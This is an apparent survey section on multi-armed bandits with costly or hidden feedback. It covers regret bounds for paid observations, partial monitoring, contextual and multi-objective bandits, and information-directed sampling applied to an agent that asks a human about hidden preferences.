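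Theorem 3 gives a lower bound on regret of order |A| + T, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of steps. The paper attributes the first term to the agent having to explore every action equally, including the poor ones. The second term arises because, after any finite number of observations, there is some probability that the wrong arm looks best. An agent that has chosen wrongly never asks again after step τ, so it loses a constant amount per step on average for as long as it runs.

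This argument holds τ fixed while T grows. But the probability of a mistake depends on τ, and an agent with a longer horizon could explore for longer. The theorem is a reason not to use the same 3,200-step exploration phase for every horizon, but it doesn't show that explore-then-exploit can't work.

Krueger and colleagues argue that when an agent must pay for feedback and knows the horizon, the best policy is to pay for a number of steps and then never again. If feedback isn't worth its price at one step, it won't be worth it at the next, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have one step fewer in which to use the answer.

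Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove this in *The Price of Knowledge*. For any policy, they construct a second one that pays for a while and then commits to a single arm, with expected regret no higher than the first policy's on any problem. The second policy simulates the first but carries out all the paid steps at the start. It then randomly picks one of the unpaid actions the first policy would have taken and repeats it until the end. On average, that action loses as much per step as the first policy's unpaid actions did. When the paid phase ends can depend on what the agent has observed, so an agent facing one excellent arm and many poor ones can stop paying early.

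Neither argument carries over unchanged to the bandit alignment problem. Both assume that the agent learns nothing from a step without payment, whereas Jeon and Van Roy's agent sees an outcome on every pull. It may therefore do well to pull arms for a while before asking anything, and it may ask again if later outcomes show that its favourite arm is worse than it seemed. These are reasons to improve on a simple two-phase rule, but they don't show how well such a rule does when its phases are the right length for the horizon.

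### Choosing a length that fits the horizon

The following derivation is heuristic. Suppose the agent pulls each of N arms n times, asks n questions about each, and then always picks the arm that looks best. The loss from exploration is proportional to Nn. For the rest of the run, the loss depends on how much worse the chosen arm is than the best one.

As in the ordinary bandit, the agent is likely to confuse two arms only if their mean rewards differ by about 1/√n or less. If the problem is drawn from a smooth prior, the best two arms are that close with probability about 1/√n. Picking the wrong one loses at most about 1/√n per step. Multiplying the probability by the loss gives an expected loss of about 1/n per step, or T/n over the whole run.

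The total is therefore about Nn + T/n. The two terms are equal when n = √(T/N), which makes regret averaged over the prior of order √T for a fixed number of arms. In the ordinary bandit, Slivkins's analysis of explore-then-exploit gave T^(2/3) because it was for the worst-case gap between the arms. Averaging over a prior adds a second factor of 1/√n because few problems have such a gap.

*Rate-optimal Bayesian Simple Regret in Best Arm Identification* (Komiyama, Ariu and colleagues, 2021) proves the 1/n rate for arms with visible rewards of 0 or 1. On any one problem with a unique best arm, the expected loss from choosing wrongly falls exponentially with the number of samples. The average over problems falls only as 1/n because in a few of them the best two arms are nearly equal. The theorem doesn't apply directly here, where the agent must estimate each mean reward from two separate parameters,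 but the errors in those estimates shrink at the same rate.

A marketing study independently supports the square root. In *Test & Roll*, Feit and Berman (2018) consider a company that tries two versions of an email on part of its customer list and sends the better one to the rest. They derive the exact test size that maximizes profit when responses and priors are normally distributed. If individual responses vary ten times as much as the versions' true averages do, their formula gives 431 customers per version for a list of 10,000 and 4,926 for a list of a million, so the test grows about 11-fold when the list grows 100-fold. They prove that average regret is at most of order √T, where T is the length of the list. They also find that it is nearly as low as the regret of Thompson sampling, which can adjust after every customer.

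We can estimate the constants for the 16-arm problem from Jeon and Van Roy's definitions. Pulling each arm once and asking one question for each loses about 16 × (0.304 + 1.804) = 33.7. Integrating over the flat priors suggests that after n such rounds, the chosen arm is worse than the best by about 0.6/n on average, once n is at least about 10. Total regret is then roughly 33.7·n + 0.6·T/n, which reaches its minimum of about 9·√T at n ≈ 0.13·√T. The table compares this with the two baselines.

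| Horizon | Best n | Regret with best n | Regret with n = 100 (τ = 3,200) | Regret with n = 500 (τ = 16,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 | 900 | 3,400 | 10,500 (still exploring) |
| 100,000 | 42 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 17,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 133 | 9,000 | 9,400 | 18,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,330 | 90,000 | 603,000 | 137,000 |

At moderate horizons, most of the baselines' regret comes from exploration, which adds about 3,400 for the shorter baseline and 16,900 for the longer one. Mistakes after exploration take about 560,000 steps to add the same amount for the shorter baseline, and about 14 million steps for the longer one. At a horizon of a million steps, the shorter baseline is close to the best this kind of agent can do. The longer one has lower total regret only after about 2.8 million steps.

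Jeon and Van Roy report that even after 100 or 500 observations of each action, the agent had still not identified the best arm in "a significant number of instances". This fits the same rough calculation, in which the agent picks the wrong arm in 15 to 20% of problems with n = 100 and in about 8% with n = 500. But the arm it picks in those cases is usually almost as good as the best, so how often an agent identifies the best arm is a poor guide to how much it loses. With n = 100, the average loss over all problems is about 0.006 per step, compared with 0.30 for an agent that never asks.

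An agent that doesn't know the horizon can work in phases. It plans its exploration for a horizon of 1,000 steps, and if the run continues, it starts again with a phase of 2,000 steps, then 4,000, and so on. Each phase's regret is about √2 times the previous phase's, so the most recent phases account for most of the total. Even if the agent discards its data at every restart, its total regret is at most about three times that of an agent that knew the horizon, and it can do better by keeping the data.

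Theorem 3 doesn't apply to this agent because it never permanently stops exploring, and Lemma 1 doesn't apply because the agent asks questions less and less often. Random timing can work for the same reasons. The best two-phase agent asks about 210 questions in 10,000 steps and 2,100 in a million. An agent that asks with probability 1/√t at step t asks about 200 in 10,000 steps and 2,000 in a million.

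Jeon and Van Roy also object that explore-then-exploit agents explore without regard to reward. This criticism is fair, but by the estimate above, exploring this way affects only the constant in the regret, not its growth rate. Their agent values equally informative pulls and questions equally, although a question adds six times as much regret. Making about 2.4 pulls for every question would lower regret from 9·√T to about 8.3·√T. Dropping poor arms early could lower it more. Komiyama and colleagues propose a rule that does this when rewards are visible. It samples every arm in a short first stage, then only the arms that could still be the best.

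The agent could also use what it has learned so far to decide when to stop asking, which would save questions when one arm is clearly ahead. Under Tucker and colleagues' rule for paid feedback, the agent stops paying once it is confident which arm is best, or once no other arm could be better by more than a small margin. The margin is the cube root of 8c·ln(2kT/δ)/T, where k is the number of arms and δ is the acceptable probability of error. With 16 arms, c = 1, δ = 0.05 and a million steps, it is about 0.05. They reason that when the possible difference is smaller than this margin, the agent would lose more by paying for feedback than by choosing the wrong arm.

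## How much regret the cost of questions forces

In Tucker and colleagues' stopping rule, the agent compares the cost of more feedback with the loss from choosing the wrong arm. Because any agent faces this tradeoff when every observation has a cost, every rule has regret of at least order T^(2/3) on some problem, whereas good rules for the ordinary bandit keep regret to about √T.

### Why the rate is T^(2/3)

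Suppose the mean rewards of two arms differ by Δ, and the agent loses c each time it asks to see a reward. An average over n observations misses the true mean by about 1/√n, so the agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell which arm is better, and it loses about c/Δ² making them. If it picks an arm without finding out, it may lose Δ on every step, or ΔT over T steps.

A sensible agent takes the option with the smaller loss, c/Δ² or ΔT, so its loss is largest at the gap Δ where the two are equal. That gap is (c/T)^(1/3), and both losses are then c^(1/3)T^(2/3). For c = 1, the gap is T^(−1/3) and the regret is T^(2/3).

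In the ordinary bandit, the agent sees the reward of every arm it pulls. Each test pull of the worse arm loses the gap Δ, so 1/Δ² test pulls lose 1/Δ in total. This equals ΔT, the loss from pulling the worse arm at every step, when Δ = 1/√T, and both losses are then √T. A smaller gap requires more tests, but each test loses less. When the reward is hidden, the fee for each observation stays the same however small the gap is. For a million steps and c = 1, the losses are as follows.

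| Gap Δ | Wrong arm on every step | Test pulls in an ordinary bandit | Fees with paid feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

When questions have a cost, the agent's regret is highest at a gap of 0.01. At a gap of 0.001, it should guess instead of asking. Even a two-phase agent can achieve √T regret on average over a smooth prior, because few problems have a gap near the worst value.

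Regret rises slowly with the price c of an observation. If c is eight times as high, the agent should buy a quarter as many observations, and its regret only doubles. If c is below about 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million steps, the fees matter less than the √T that the agent would lose even if observations were free.

### Games in which feedback differs from reward

Partial monitoring is the theory of games in which what a player sees can differ from what the player earns. The player knows in advance which reward and which signal each combination of action and outcome produces. Gábor Bartók and colleagues showed in 2014 that for nearly all games with finitely many actions and outcomes, worst-case regret grows at one of four rates, apart from logarithmic factors. Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári completed the classification in 2019.

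Variations on one game can illustrate all four rates. A grocer receives a stream of melons and doesn't know what share of them is ripe. She can sell a melon whole, which earns 1 if it is ripe and 0 if it isn't, or have it made into fruit salad, which always earns 1/2. Selling whole melons is better if more than half are ripe, but buyers give her no feedback.

| Regret grows like | What changes in the game | Why |
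|---|---|---|
| 0 | An unripe melon also sells for 1/2 | Selling whole is never worse, so she has nothing to learn |
| √T | She cuts the melons for the salad herself and sees if they are ripe | When the two options are nearly tied, cutting a melon to learn loses almost nothing |
| T^(2/3) | Someone else makes the salad, but she can send a melon to a laboratory, which earns 0 | A laboratory test loses about 1/2 even when the other two options are tied |
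| T | Someone else makes the salad and there is no laboratory | She can never find out which option is better |

The order of regret in a game depends on which actions the player must take to compare two nearly tied actions that could each be the best. If the player can always compare them by taking only actions that are nearly as good, regret is of order √T. If some comparison requires a clearly worse action, regret is of order T^(2/3).

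A bandit in which the agent loses c each time it asks to see a reward belongs in the T^(2/3) regret class. Pulling an arm and asking always earns c less than pulling the same arm without asking, so asking is never the best action, but the agent learns nothing unless it asks. If c is zero, the problem moves to the √T class. In the beta-Bernoulli problem, an agent that uses greedy choice, Thompson sampling or optimism never asks, so it learns nothing about the arms.

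### A lower bound and a rule that matches it

Tucker and colleagues prove that worst-case regret is at least of order c^(1/3)T^(2/3), where c is the cost of a question. The T^(2/3) growth was already known from partial monitoring, and they add the dependence on c.

The proof uses K coins as arms, each earning 1 for heads and 0 for tails. All the coins are fair except one, chosen at random, which lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2. The proof first treats all the coins as fair. The agent can't pull every coin often, so with probability at least 1/3 it pulls the randomly chosen coin at most 6T/K times. Making that coin slightly better changes the agent's behaviour only through the flips it asks to see, and n such flips change the probability of any event by at most ε√n. So with probability at least 1/3 − ε√n, the agent still pulls the better coin at most 6T/K times, and it loses ε/2 on average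 each time it pulls a different one.

Tucker and colleagues then set ε to (c/T)^(1/3), add the fees cn, and let the agent choose the n that minimizes the total. With 16 arms, the remaining regret is about 0.08·c^(1/3)T^(2/3), or 800 in a million steps with c = 1. The proof doesn't cover six or fewer arms, because 6T/K is then at least T, and an agent could pull the good arm on every step and still count as neglecting it.

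Their rule of paying for the first n steps and then stopping has the same growth rate. If the bandit rule that picks the arms has regret of at most √n over those steps, total regret is at most

cn + T/√n.

With the chosen n, the total comes to about 1.9·c^(1/3)T^(2/3). A third of it is fees for questions, and the rest is the most the agent can lose by pulling the wrong arms.

The bound relies on the assumption that the agent does no worse after it stops asking about rewards. The agent can guarantee this by choosing at random one of the n pulls it asked about and repeating that arm until the end. Its expected loss per step then equals its average loss per step while it was asking.

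In simulations with two arms and c = 1, this fixed rule performed almost the same at every gap, because the agent does not use what it sees to decide when to stop paying. Rules that use these observations usually saved fees on easy problems. An earlier heuristic by Krueger and colleagues stops paying sooner and picks the wrong arm more often. It did better than Tucker and colleagues' best adaptive rule when the gap was small and the horizon short, and worse when the gap was larger or the horizon longer.

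### Unequal costs and related arms

Feedback on some arms may cost far more than on others. Checking a long legal argument may take an expert, while a person can check a short factual answer quickly. Schur and colleagues let each arm have its own observation cost and prove that if the arms are unrelated, worst-case regret is of order C^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, where C is the total cost of observing each arm once.

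Suppose fifteen arms cost 1 to observe and one costs 50. Then C is 65, and its cube root is 4.0. If all sixteen cost 50, C would be 800, and its cube root 9.3. Using the highest cost for every arm would therefore greatly overstate how much one expensive arm adds to the forced regret.

The lower bound holds for two or more arms. When no single arm accounts for a quarter of C, the proof starts from a problem where all arms are equally good, so the agent loses only the fees it pays. The proof then makes one arm better by Δ, chosen at random with probability proportional to its price. To detect the better arm whichever one it is, the agent has to buy about 1/Δ² observations of each arm, for a total of about C/Δ². If it spends much less, there is some arm whose advantage it is likely to miss, and it then loses about ΔT. When one arm does account for a quarter of C, it is enough to make that arm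 slightly better or slightly worse than the rest.

If all K arms have the same price, regret is proportional to K^(1/3). The formula that Tucker and colleagues derive already gives K^(1/3) if the agent uses an optimistic rule for a fixed number of paid steps, because the regret of such a rule over n observed steps is about √(Kn). This casts doubt on the claim by Schur and colleagues that K^(1/3) improves on the K^(2/3) in the earlier work.

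The larger advance applies when similar arms tend to have similar rewards, so the agent can learn about an expensive arm by observing cheap ones that resemble it. Schur and colleagues replace C with a measure based on information gain. For each cost level, they take the most the agent could learn about the arms that cost at least that much, and they add this up over all cost levels. A group of expensive arms adds little if a few observations would reveal almost everything about it.

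The main algorithm of Schur and colleagues compares the arm with the best guaranteed reward to the arms that might still be better. Among those, it favours the ones that cost less to observe, and it stops paying for observations when none could be better by enough to matter. In one test with 50 arms and 2,000 steps, every arm but one cost 1 to observe. As the cost of observing that arm rose, the algorithm's regret hardly changed, while the regret of the older rules rose. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older rules, which were designed for equal costs and were run as if every arm had the highest cost.

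A second test is weaker evidence for learning from related arms. The agent in this test knows the rewards of the expensive arms almost exactly from the start, so it has little reason to observe those arms or similar ones.

For a fixed bandit, regret grows much more slowly than in the worst case, as it does when feedback is free. Schur and colleagues show that it grows like log T times a sum over the arms, where an arm that is worse than the best by Δ and costs c to observe contributes (Δ + c)/Δ². With Δ = 0.1 and c = 1, the contribution is 110, compared with 10 if observations are free. The best arm contributes too, because the agent has to pay to confirm that it is good, whereas in an ordinary bandit it can confirm this for free by pulling the arm.

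### When the best arm varies from case to case

The right painkiller may depend on the patient. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a description of the current case before it acts. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) describes each case by d numbers and assumes that an arm's average loss is a weighted sum of those numbers, with unknown weights for each arm.

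Their agent can pay c to see the reward any arm would have given, including arms it didn't pull. Yevgeny Seldin and colleagues introduced this form of paid observation in 2014 and found the T^(2/3) rate for bandits without contexts. In Tucker and colleagues' model, the agent can pay only for the arm it pulls. Observing arms without pulling them lets the agent avoid losing reward on poor arms, but it still pays the fee, so the exponent is the same.

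The lower bound for cases that differ follows from the one without contexts. Suppose there are d equally common kinds of patient, and nothing the agent learns about one kind applies to another. It then faces d separate bandits of about T/d steps each. With K arms, each forces regret of order (cK)^(1/3)(T/d)^(2/3), so together they force

d × (cK)^(1/3)(T/d)^(2/3) = (cKd)^(1/3)T^(2/3).

Ten kinds of patient thus multiply the forced regret by 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. Baudry and colleagues give two algorithms that match this rate up to logarithmic and smaller terms. They do so even if an adversary changes the arms' weights from step to step, as long as the adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance.

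The same algorithms have much lower regret if the weights never change and the best arm for each kind of case beats the others by at least Δ. An agent needs about log T/Δ² observations of a worse arm to rule it out. In an ordinary bandit, each of these observations adds Δ to the regret, so the total is log T/Δ. Here, the fee c for each question does not shrink with the gap, so the total is c·log T/Δ² for each arm and each kind of case.

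Neither algorithm reaches this figure. In one, the agent observes every arm with the same probability in every case. Its regret grows like log T, but the bound becomes much worse when some cases are rare, and even with d equally common kinds of case the bound is about d² times too large. In the other, the probability of observing depends on the arm and the case. This removes the problem with rare cases, but the bound contains (log T)³, which at a million steps is about 190 times log T. Both algorithms require the agent to know exactly how common each case is, which a real clinic would have to estimate.

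Tucker and colleagues tested a more practical rule on records of news articles that Yahoo had shown at random on its front page. The agent pays to see a reader's reaction only if it expects the reaction to lower a bound on its future regret by more than the fee. Over 1,000 steps, with fees of 0.01 and 0.1, it did as well as a linear model trained on all the records without paying any fees. The rule that pays for a fixed number of steps did poorly because it bought too many reactions.

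### A lower bound for the bandit alignment problem

Jeon and Van Roy don't give a worst-case lower bound, but one should follow from the result for paid observations. The argument below is an inference and does not appear in either paper.

If φ = 1 for every arm in the beta-Bernoulli problem, and the agent knows this, then every arm always produces outcome 1. Arm a earns θ_a on every pull, and the agent learns nothing by pulling it. If the agent asks about arm a, the human answers 1 with probability θ_a. Asking is therefore like observing a yes/no reward, at the cost of a question, whose mean is what the arm earns per pull.

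The remaining difference between the two problems is what an agent earns when it gathers information. An agent that observes the reward of a pull loses 1 but still gets that reward, so it earns θ_a − 1 on average. An agent that asks a question in Jeon and Van Roy's problem earns −1, which is no better. We can therefore turn any agent for their problem into an agent for the other by replacing each question with an observed pull of the same arm. The new agent sees the same answers with the same probabilities and earns at least as much. It must have regret of order T^(2/3) on some instance, so the original agent has at least as much regret on the matching instance. The same bound holds for an agent that also has to learn φ, because it can't do better than one that already knows φ.

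With 16 arms, the constant from Tucker and colleagues' proof gives a forced regret of about 800 over a million steps. This is the worst case over the human's preferences, so it doesn't contradict the lower rate for regret averaged over a smooth prior. The bound for information-directed sampling is also for regret averaged over a prior.

Having to learn φ as well as θ does not seem to raise the exponent. If the agent pulls each of N arms n times and asks n questions about each, it can estimate every arm's mean reward to within about 1/√n. Its regret is then at most Nn + T/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The two terms are equal at n = (T/N)^(2/3), which gives N^(1/3)T^(2/3), the same growth as for paid observations with equal prices. With 16 arms and a million steps, guarding against the hardest possible human takes about 1,600 questions per arm, roughly twelve times the 133 or so needed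 to minimise average regret under the flat prior.

### Learning both sides when feedback is free

The T^(2/3) rate arises because the agent's questions have a cost, not because it has two things to learn. If the human gave a free answer about an arm after every pull, the agent could treat each match between outcome and answer as a reward of 1. These rewards would be correct on average, so the agent could use an ordinary bandit rule. Its regret would be of order √(NT log T), even though it started without knowing φ or θ.

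Cao and colleagues study free feedback in more detail for multi-objective bandits, where the reward is a weighted sum of an arm's scores on D objectives. The weights vary at random from step to step around fixed averages that the agent doesn't know. They first show that if at least two arms offer different trade-offs, so that neither is better on every objective, any rule that ignores the user's preferences has linear regret for some users, even if it learns about the arms.

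In the simpler setting, the user reveals the current weights after every pull. The agent averages the weights it has seen and, separately, each arm's scores. As in any optimistic rule, it adds a bonus to the scores of arms it has rarely tried, then picks the arm with the highest weighted sum.

For a fixed set of arms, the regret from errors in the scores grows like log T. The regret from errors in the weights stays below a constant as T grows, because the agent sees a set of weights at every step, and the probability that their average after t steps is far enough off to change which arm looks best falls exponentially with t. But in the bandit alignment problem, each further answer about preferences has a cost, so the agent can't rely on errors in θ disappearing while it does something else.

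In the hidden-preference setting, the agent has to infer the weights from the separate scores and the overall rating. It can use regression, but some arms are more informative than others. Cao and colleagues give an example with two objectives and average weights of 0.5 each. The regression estimates weights of 0.44 and 0.57 from 80 pulls of an arm that averages 0.2 on both objectives. It estimates 0.23 and 0.77 from 80 pulls of a better arm that averages 0.8 on both.

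Cao and colleagues explain that random changes in the weights change the overall rating more when the scores are high. The estimates fit this explanation. Both pairs add up to about 1, so the agent has learned the total weight of the two objectives from either arm. To learn how the user divides this weight between them, it needs pulls on which the two scores differ, and the extra noise from high scores can hide the effect of those differences.

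The algorithm corrects for this noise by weighting each observation by one over the sum of its squared scores, so a pull with scores of 0.2 and 0.2 counts 16 times as much as one with scores of 0.8 and 0.8. When the agent picks an arm, it uses one bonus that favours arms with uncertain scores and another that favours arms likely to improve its estimate of the preference weights. The second bonus is needed because, unlike in the simpler setting, the arm the agent pulls affects what it learns about preferences.

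Cao and colleagues summarise the resulting regret as growing like D√T, up to logarithmic factors. The √T growth is expected because the overall rating is the reward itself, so an ordinary optimistic rule could ignore the separate scores and still achieve regret of √(KT log T) with K arms. The full bound includes a term of the same size, so it does not show that the more elaborate method helps a single user.

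The method has a clearer advantage when many users share the same arms. In the version Cao and colleagues published at AAAI in 2026, the agent estimates each user's weights separately but pools the scores from all users. Once it knows what a hotel is like, it only has to learn what a new guest cares about. An ordinary bandit rule that used only that guest's overall ratings would have to try the hotels again.

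## Information-directed sampling

An agent in the beta-Bernoulli problem needs a rule that makes it ask while it is unsure which arm is best and stop as it becomes sure. Russo and Van Roy designed information-directed sampling (IDS) for bandits in which the most informative action may be a poor one, and Jeon and Van Roy apply it to hidden rewards.

### The ratio and the rule

At each step the agent works out two numbers for every action from its current beliefs. The first is expected regret, Δ, the average reward it expects from the best arm, whichever that is, minus the average reward it expects from the action. The second is information gain, g. In Jeon and Van Roy's version this is the expected reduction in uncertainty about φ and θ together. If the agent picks its action at random with probabilities π, then Δ(π) and g(π) are the weighted averages of these numbers. The information ratio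 is

Γ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π).

IDS chooses the action probabilities π that minimize this ratio, and the agent draws its action from them. Because the regret is squared, an action with twice the regret must be four times as informative to have the same ratio.

Randomizing between two actions can give a much lower ratio than taking either one alone. Suppose one action loses 0.1 and gains 0.001 nats, and another loses 1 and gains 0.1 nats. Both have a ratio of 10. If the agent takes the second action with probability 1/11 and the first otherwise, it loses 0.18 and gains 0.01 nats on average, so the ratio is 3.3.

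The agent never needs to mix more than two actions, as Russo and Van Roy prove algebraically. The result can also be seen geometrically. Each action can be plotted as a point, with its regret on the horizontal axis and its information gain on the vertical axis. The mixtures fill the polygon around these points. For any given regret, more information means a lower ratio, so the best mixture lies on the polygon's upper edge, which consists of straight lines between pairs of actions. With 16 arms and 16 questions, the agent can therefore find the best mixture by checking 496 pairs.

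Russo and Van Roy use a small example to show why a rule of this kind has to randomise. One arm is known to pay 1/2 on average, and the other pays either 3/4 or 1/4. Suppose the agent always takes the same action when it has the same beliefs. If it ever pulls the known arm, it learns nothing, so its beliefs don't change and it pulls that arm forever. If it never pulls the known arm, it stays with the other one even when that pays 1/4. Either way, regret grows linearly with the horizon for some starting belief. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, study a similar problem, with one fair coin and one coin of unknown bias, and find that the regret of IDS grows only logarithmically with the horizon.

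IDS also limits how much the agent gives up to learn, because its expected regret in any step is at most twice that of the action that currently looks best. Let m be the expected regret of that action, and suppose the chosen mixture has expected regret Δ greater than 2m. Moving a small share p of the probability to the best-looking action lowers the information gain by at most a fraction p. It lowers the squared regret by a fraction of about 2p(Δ − m)/Δ, which is more than p because Δ is more than 2m. The ratio of squared regret to information gain would fall, so the original mixture did not minimize it.

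This is why the agent eventually asks so rarely. If the best-looking arm has an expected regret of 0.01 and asking a question has an expected regret of 1.8, the agent can ask on at most about one step in 180, a limit that doesn't apply to an agent that explores at a constant rate.

### The first few hundred steps

The figures for the 16-arm problem in this subsection follow by arithmetic from Jeon and Van Roy's definitions and are not in their paper. At the start, the expected regret is 0.304 for every arm and 1.804 for every question. Each of the 32 actions yields 0.193 nats of information. The ratio is 0.304²/0.193 ≈ 0.48 for an arm and 1.804²/0.193 ≈ 16.9 for a question, so the agent pulls an arm.

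A second pull of the same arm would yield only 0.137 nats, so the agent cycles repeatedly through all sixteen arms. Its expected regret stays at 0.304 on average until it has an answer, but after n pulls of an arm, the next pull yields only about 1/(2(n + 2)) nats. The table shows how the ratios change if the agent still hasn't asked anything.

| Pulls of each arm | Gain from the next pull | Ratio if it pulls | Ratio if it asks | Best share of questions | Ratio of the best mixture |
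|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.48 | 16.9 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 2.2 | 16.9 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 26 | 0.018 | 5.2 | 16.9 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 0.0096 | 9.6 | 16.9 | 10% | 7.4 |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 18.9 | 16.9 | 15% | 8.5 |

Asking some questions becomes worthwhile well before asking alone has a lower ratio than pulling an arm. If the agent asks on a small share q of steps, its regret rises by 1.5q, which raises the squared regret by a fraction of about 9.9q. The information gain rises by a fraction q(0.193/g − 1), where g is the gain from a pull. Asking therefore starts to lower the ratio when a question is about 10.9 times as informative as a pull, which happens after about 26 pulls of each arm. The agent asks its first question after roughly 416 steps, when its cumulative regret is about 126.

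Learning about the world first is sensible, as explained earlier, but the length of the delay is harder to justify. A loss of 126 hardly matters over a million steps, but an agent that runs for only 400 steps never asks anything. A question about an arm with a known φ of 0.9 would recover the reward lost by asking in about 23 steps. The ratio includes neither the horizon nor the number of steps left, and Russo and Van Roy leave a version that uses them to future work.

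### Regret as a price times a quantity

Jeon and Van Roy's Theorem 6 bounds the regret of any rule, including IDS, in terms of its information ratios. Let Δ_t, g_t and Γ_t be the expected regret, information gain and information ratio in step t, given everything the agent has seen.

1. By the definition of the ratio, Δ_t = √(Γ_t × g_t).
2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a sum of such square roots. It gives ΣΔ_t ≤ √(ΣΓ_t) × √(Σg_t), and the same holds after averaging over everything that might happen in the run.
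3. The average of Σg_t is the total information that the agent's whole history gives it about φ and θ. This is the chain rule of mutual information, by which the gains from successive observations add up without double counting. Call the total I_T.

The result is

regret ≤ √(expected sum of the ratios) × √I_T.

The ratio measures how much regret the agent incurs for the information it gains, and I_T is the amount of information it can still acquire. If the ratio stays below a fixed level, the first factor grows like √T, and so does regret, apart from the growth of I_T.

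That growth is slow because each observation of a parameter is less informative than the one before, although the agent could go on learning about φ and θ forever, since they are continuous. Jeon and Van Roy prove that I_T is at most |A| ln(4T), where |A| is the number of actions. For 32 actions and a million steps, this is 487 nats. Adding up their upper bounds for single observations gives a tighter limit of (|A|/2) × ln(1 + T/|A|), which is 166 nats in the same example.

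The difficulty is in bounding the information ratio. In the ordinary bandit, Russo and Van Roy show that the ratio of IDS never exceeds |A|/2. They prove this bound for Thompson sampling, and it carries over to IDS because IDS minimises the ratio. In the alignment problem, this comparison gives no useful bound. An agent that uses Thompson sampling never asks the human, so its regret per step stays the same while its pulls reveal less and less. After 1,000 pulls of each arm, its ratio is about 185, and it rises without limit.

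### From the ratio to a growth rate

Jeon and Van Roy therefore compare IDS with a version of Thompson sampling that asks questions. This rule picks an arm as Thompson sampling would, then asks about that arm with probability ε and pulls it otherwise. Since IDS minimises the ratio at every step, any bound on this rule's ratio also applies to IDS. Nobody has to run the rule, so ε can be chosen to make the bound as small as possible.

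They split the squared regret of this rule into a part from pulling the wrong arm and a part from asking. The first part contributes about |A|/ε to the ratio in each step, because a rule that seldom asks learns slowly about θ. The second part is at most 8ε². To turn it into a ratio they divide by the least an observation could yield. No action can have been taken more than T times, so they set this at about 1/(4T) nats, and the second part contributes at most 32ε²T per step. Summing over T steps and multiplying by the information total gives Theorem 20:

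regret ≤ √( |A|T(1 − ε)²/min(ε, 1 − ε) + 32ε²T² ) × √( |A| ln 4T ).

For the final result, Theorem 9, they replace ε² by the larger quantity ε and set ε = √(|A|/T). Both terms under the first root are then of order |A|^(1/2)T^(3/2), and regret is at most

√(33 ln 4T) × |A|^(3/4) × T^(3/4).

The replacement makes the algebra easier but raises the growth rate. If we take their lemmas as given, keep ε² and set ε = (|A|/T)^(1/3), both terms are of order |A|^(2/3)T^(4/3). The same theorem then yields √(33 ln 4T) × |A|^(5/6) × T^(2/3) for horizons of at least 8|A| steps. The exponent of |A| is slightly higher, but the bound is lower whenever T is larger than |A|. (One of the lemmas overstates the information in an action's first observation, which is 0.193 nats and not at least 0.25. Correcting this changes only the constants.)

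Both bounds are sublinear. This is the theorem's main point, because none of the standard rules that Jeon and Van Roy examine achieves sublinear regret. But neither bound is informative at realistic horizons. With 32 actions and a million steps, the published bound is 9.5 million, while an agent that only asked questions would lose 1.8 million.

Bounding the cube of the regret instead of its square gives a better bound. *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2025) uses a ratio with cubed regret for another class of problems. The argument below applies the idea to the alignment problem. It is not in Jeon and Van Roy's paper, though it uses one of their inequalities.

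Let N be the number of arms, and let x be the expected regret of ordinary Thompson sampling at some step. The inequality implies that one pull of the arm it picks and one question about that arm would together yield at least 2x²/N nats on average. Now let the comparison rule ask a question with probability x/2, so that it asks less often as uncertainty falls. A question adds at most 2 to the regret, so the rule's expected regret is at most x + 2 × x/2 = 2x. The rule takes each of the two actions with probability at least x/2, so its expected information gain is at least x/2 × 2x²/N = x³/N nats. Its information ratio is therefore at most (2x)²/(x³/N) = 4N/x, and IDS's ratio is no higher.

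The regret of IDS is at most twice that of the best-looking arm, which is no more than x. Multiplying the bound on its ratio by this regret of at most 2x gives Δ³/g ≤ 8N at every step. So Δ is at most the cube root of 8N × g, and averaging over T steps gives

regret ≤ (8N × I_T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

With the tighter limit on I_T, the bound grows like |A|^(2/3)T^(2/3), apart from the cube root of a logarithm. The table compares the three bounds for 16 arms. The last column gives the horizon at which each bound, measured per step, falls below 0.304, the loss per step of an agent that never asks.

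| Bound | Growth with T, ignoring logarithms | Value at T = 1,000,000 | Beats never asking after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 9 | T^(3/4) | 9,500,000 | 4 × 10¹² steps |
| Theorem 20 with a better ε | T^(2/3) | 4,000,000 | 4.5 × 10⁹ steps |
| Cubed ratio | T^(2/3) | 280,000 | 740,000 steps |

Even the last bound is about thirty times the regret of 9,000 estimated earlier for an explore-then-exploit agent that knows its horizon. This doesn't show that IDS does worse, because its actual regret may be far below the bound.

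### Which information should count

In Russo and Van Roy's original rule, g measures only information about which action is best. Jeon and Van Roy measure information about all of φ and θ, and don't explain the change. A drawback is that a first question yields the same information about θ whatever the agent knows about φ, so the agent is indifferent between asking about an arm with φ = 0.9 and one with φ = 1/2, where the answer is worthless.

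The indifference persists. The gain from a question depends only on the earlier answers about the same arm, so the agent spreads its questions roughly evenly over all sixteen arms, including those it has no prospect of using. Under the original rule, the agent would gain almost nothing from asking about an arm with φ = 1/2 and would concentrate its questions on arms that might be the best.

Counting all information also distorts the balance between pulls and questions. Once pulling the best-looking arm yields little new information, the agent compares the other actions by how much extra regret they add per nat. Pulling a typical other arm adds about 0.3 regret and asking a question adds 1.8, so the agent makes about six such pulls for every question. The earlier estimate for explore-then-exploit puts the best ratio at about 2.4. The information in the nth observation falls like 1/n, but its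 effect on the error of the estimate falls like 1/n², so the agent keeps collecting outcomes after they have stopped being much use.

Russo and Van Roy use the example of a shop to warn against rewarding irrelevant information. The shop can display any set of its products, and the customer takes her favourite from whatever is on display, so the shop does best by displaying everything. But a shop that adds a fixed bonus for learning about her preferences will remove her favourite to find out her second choice, then remove that to find out her third, and so on.

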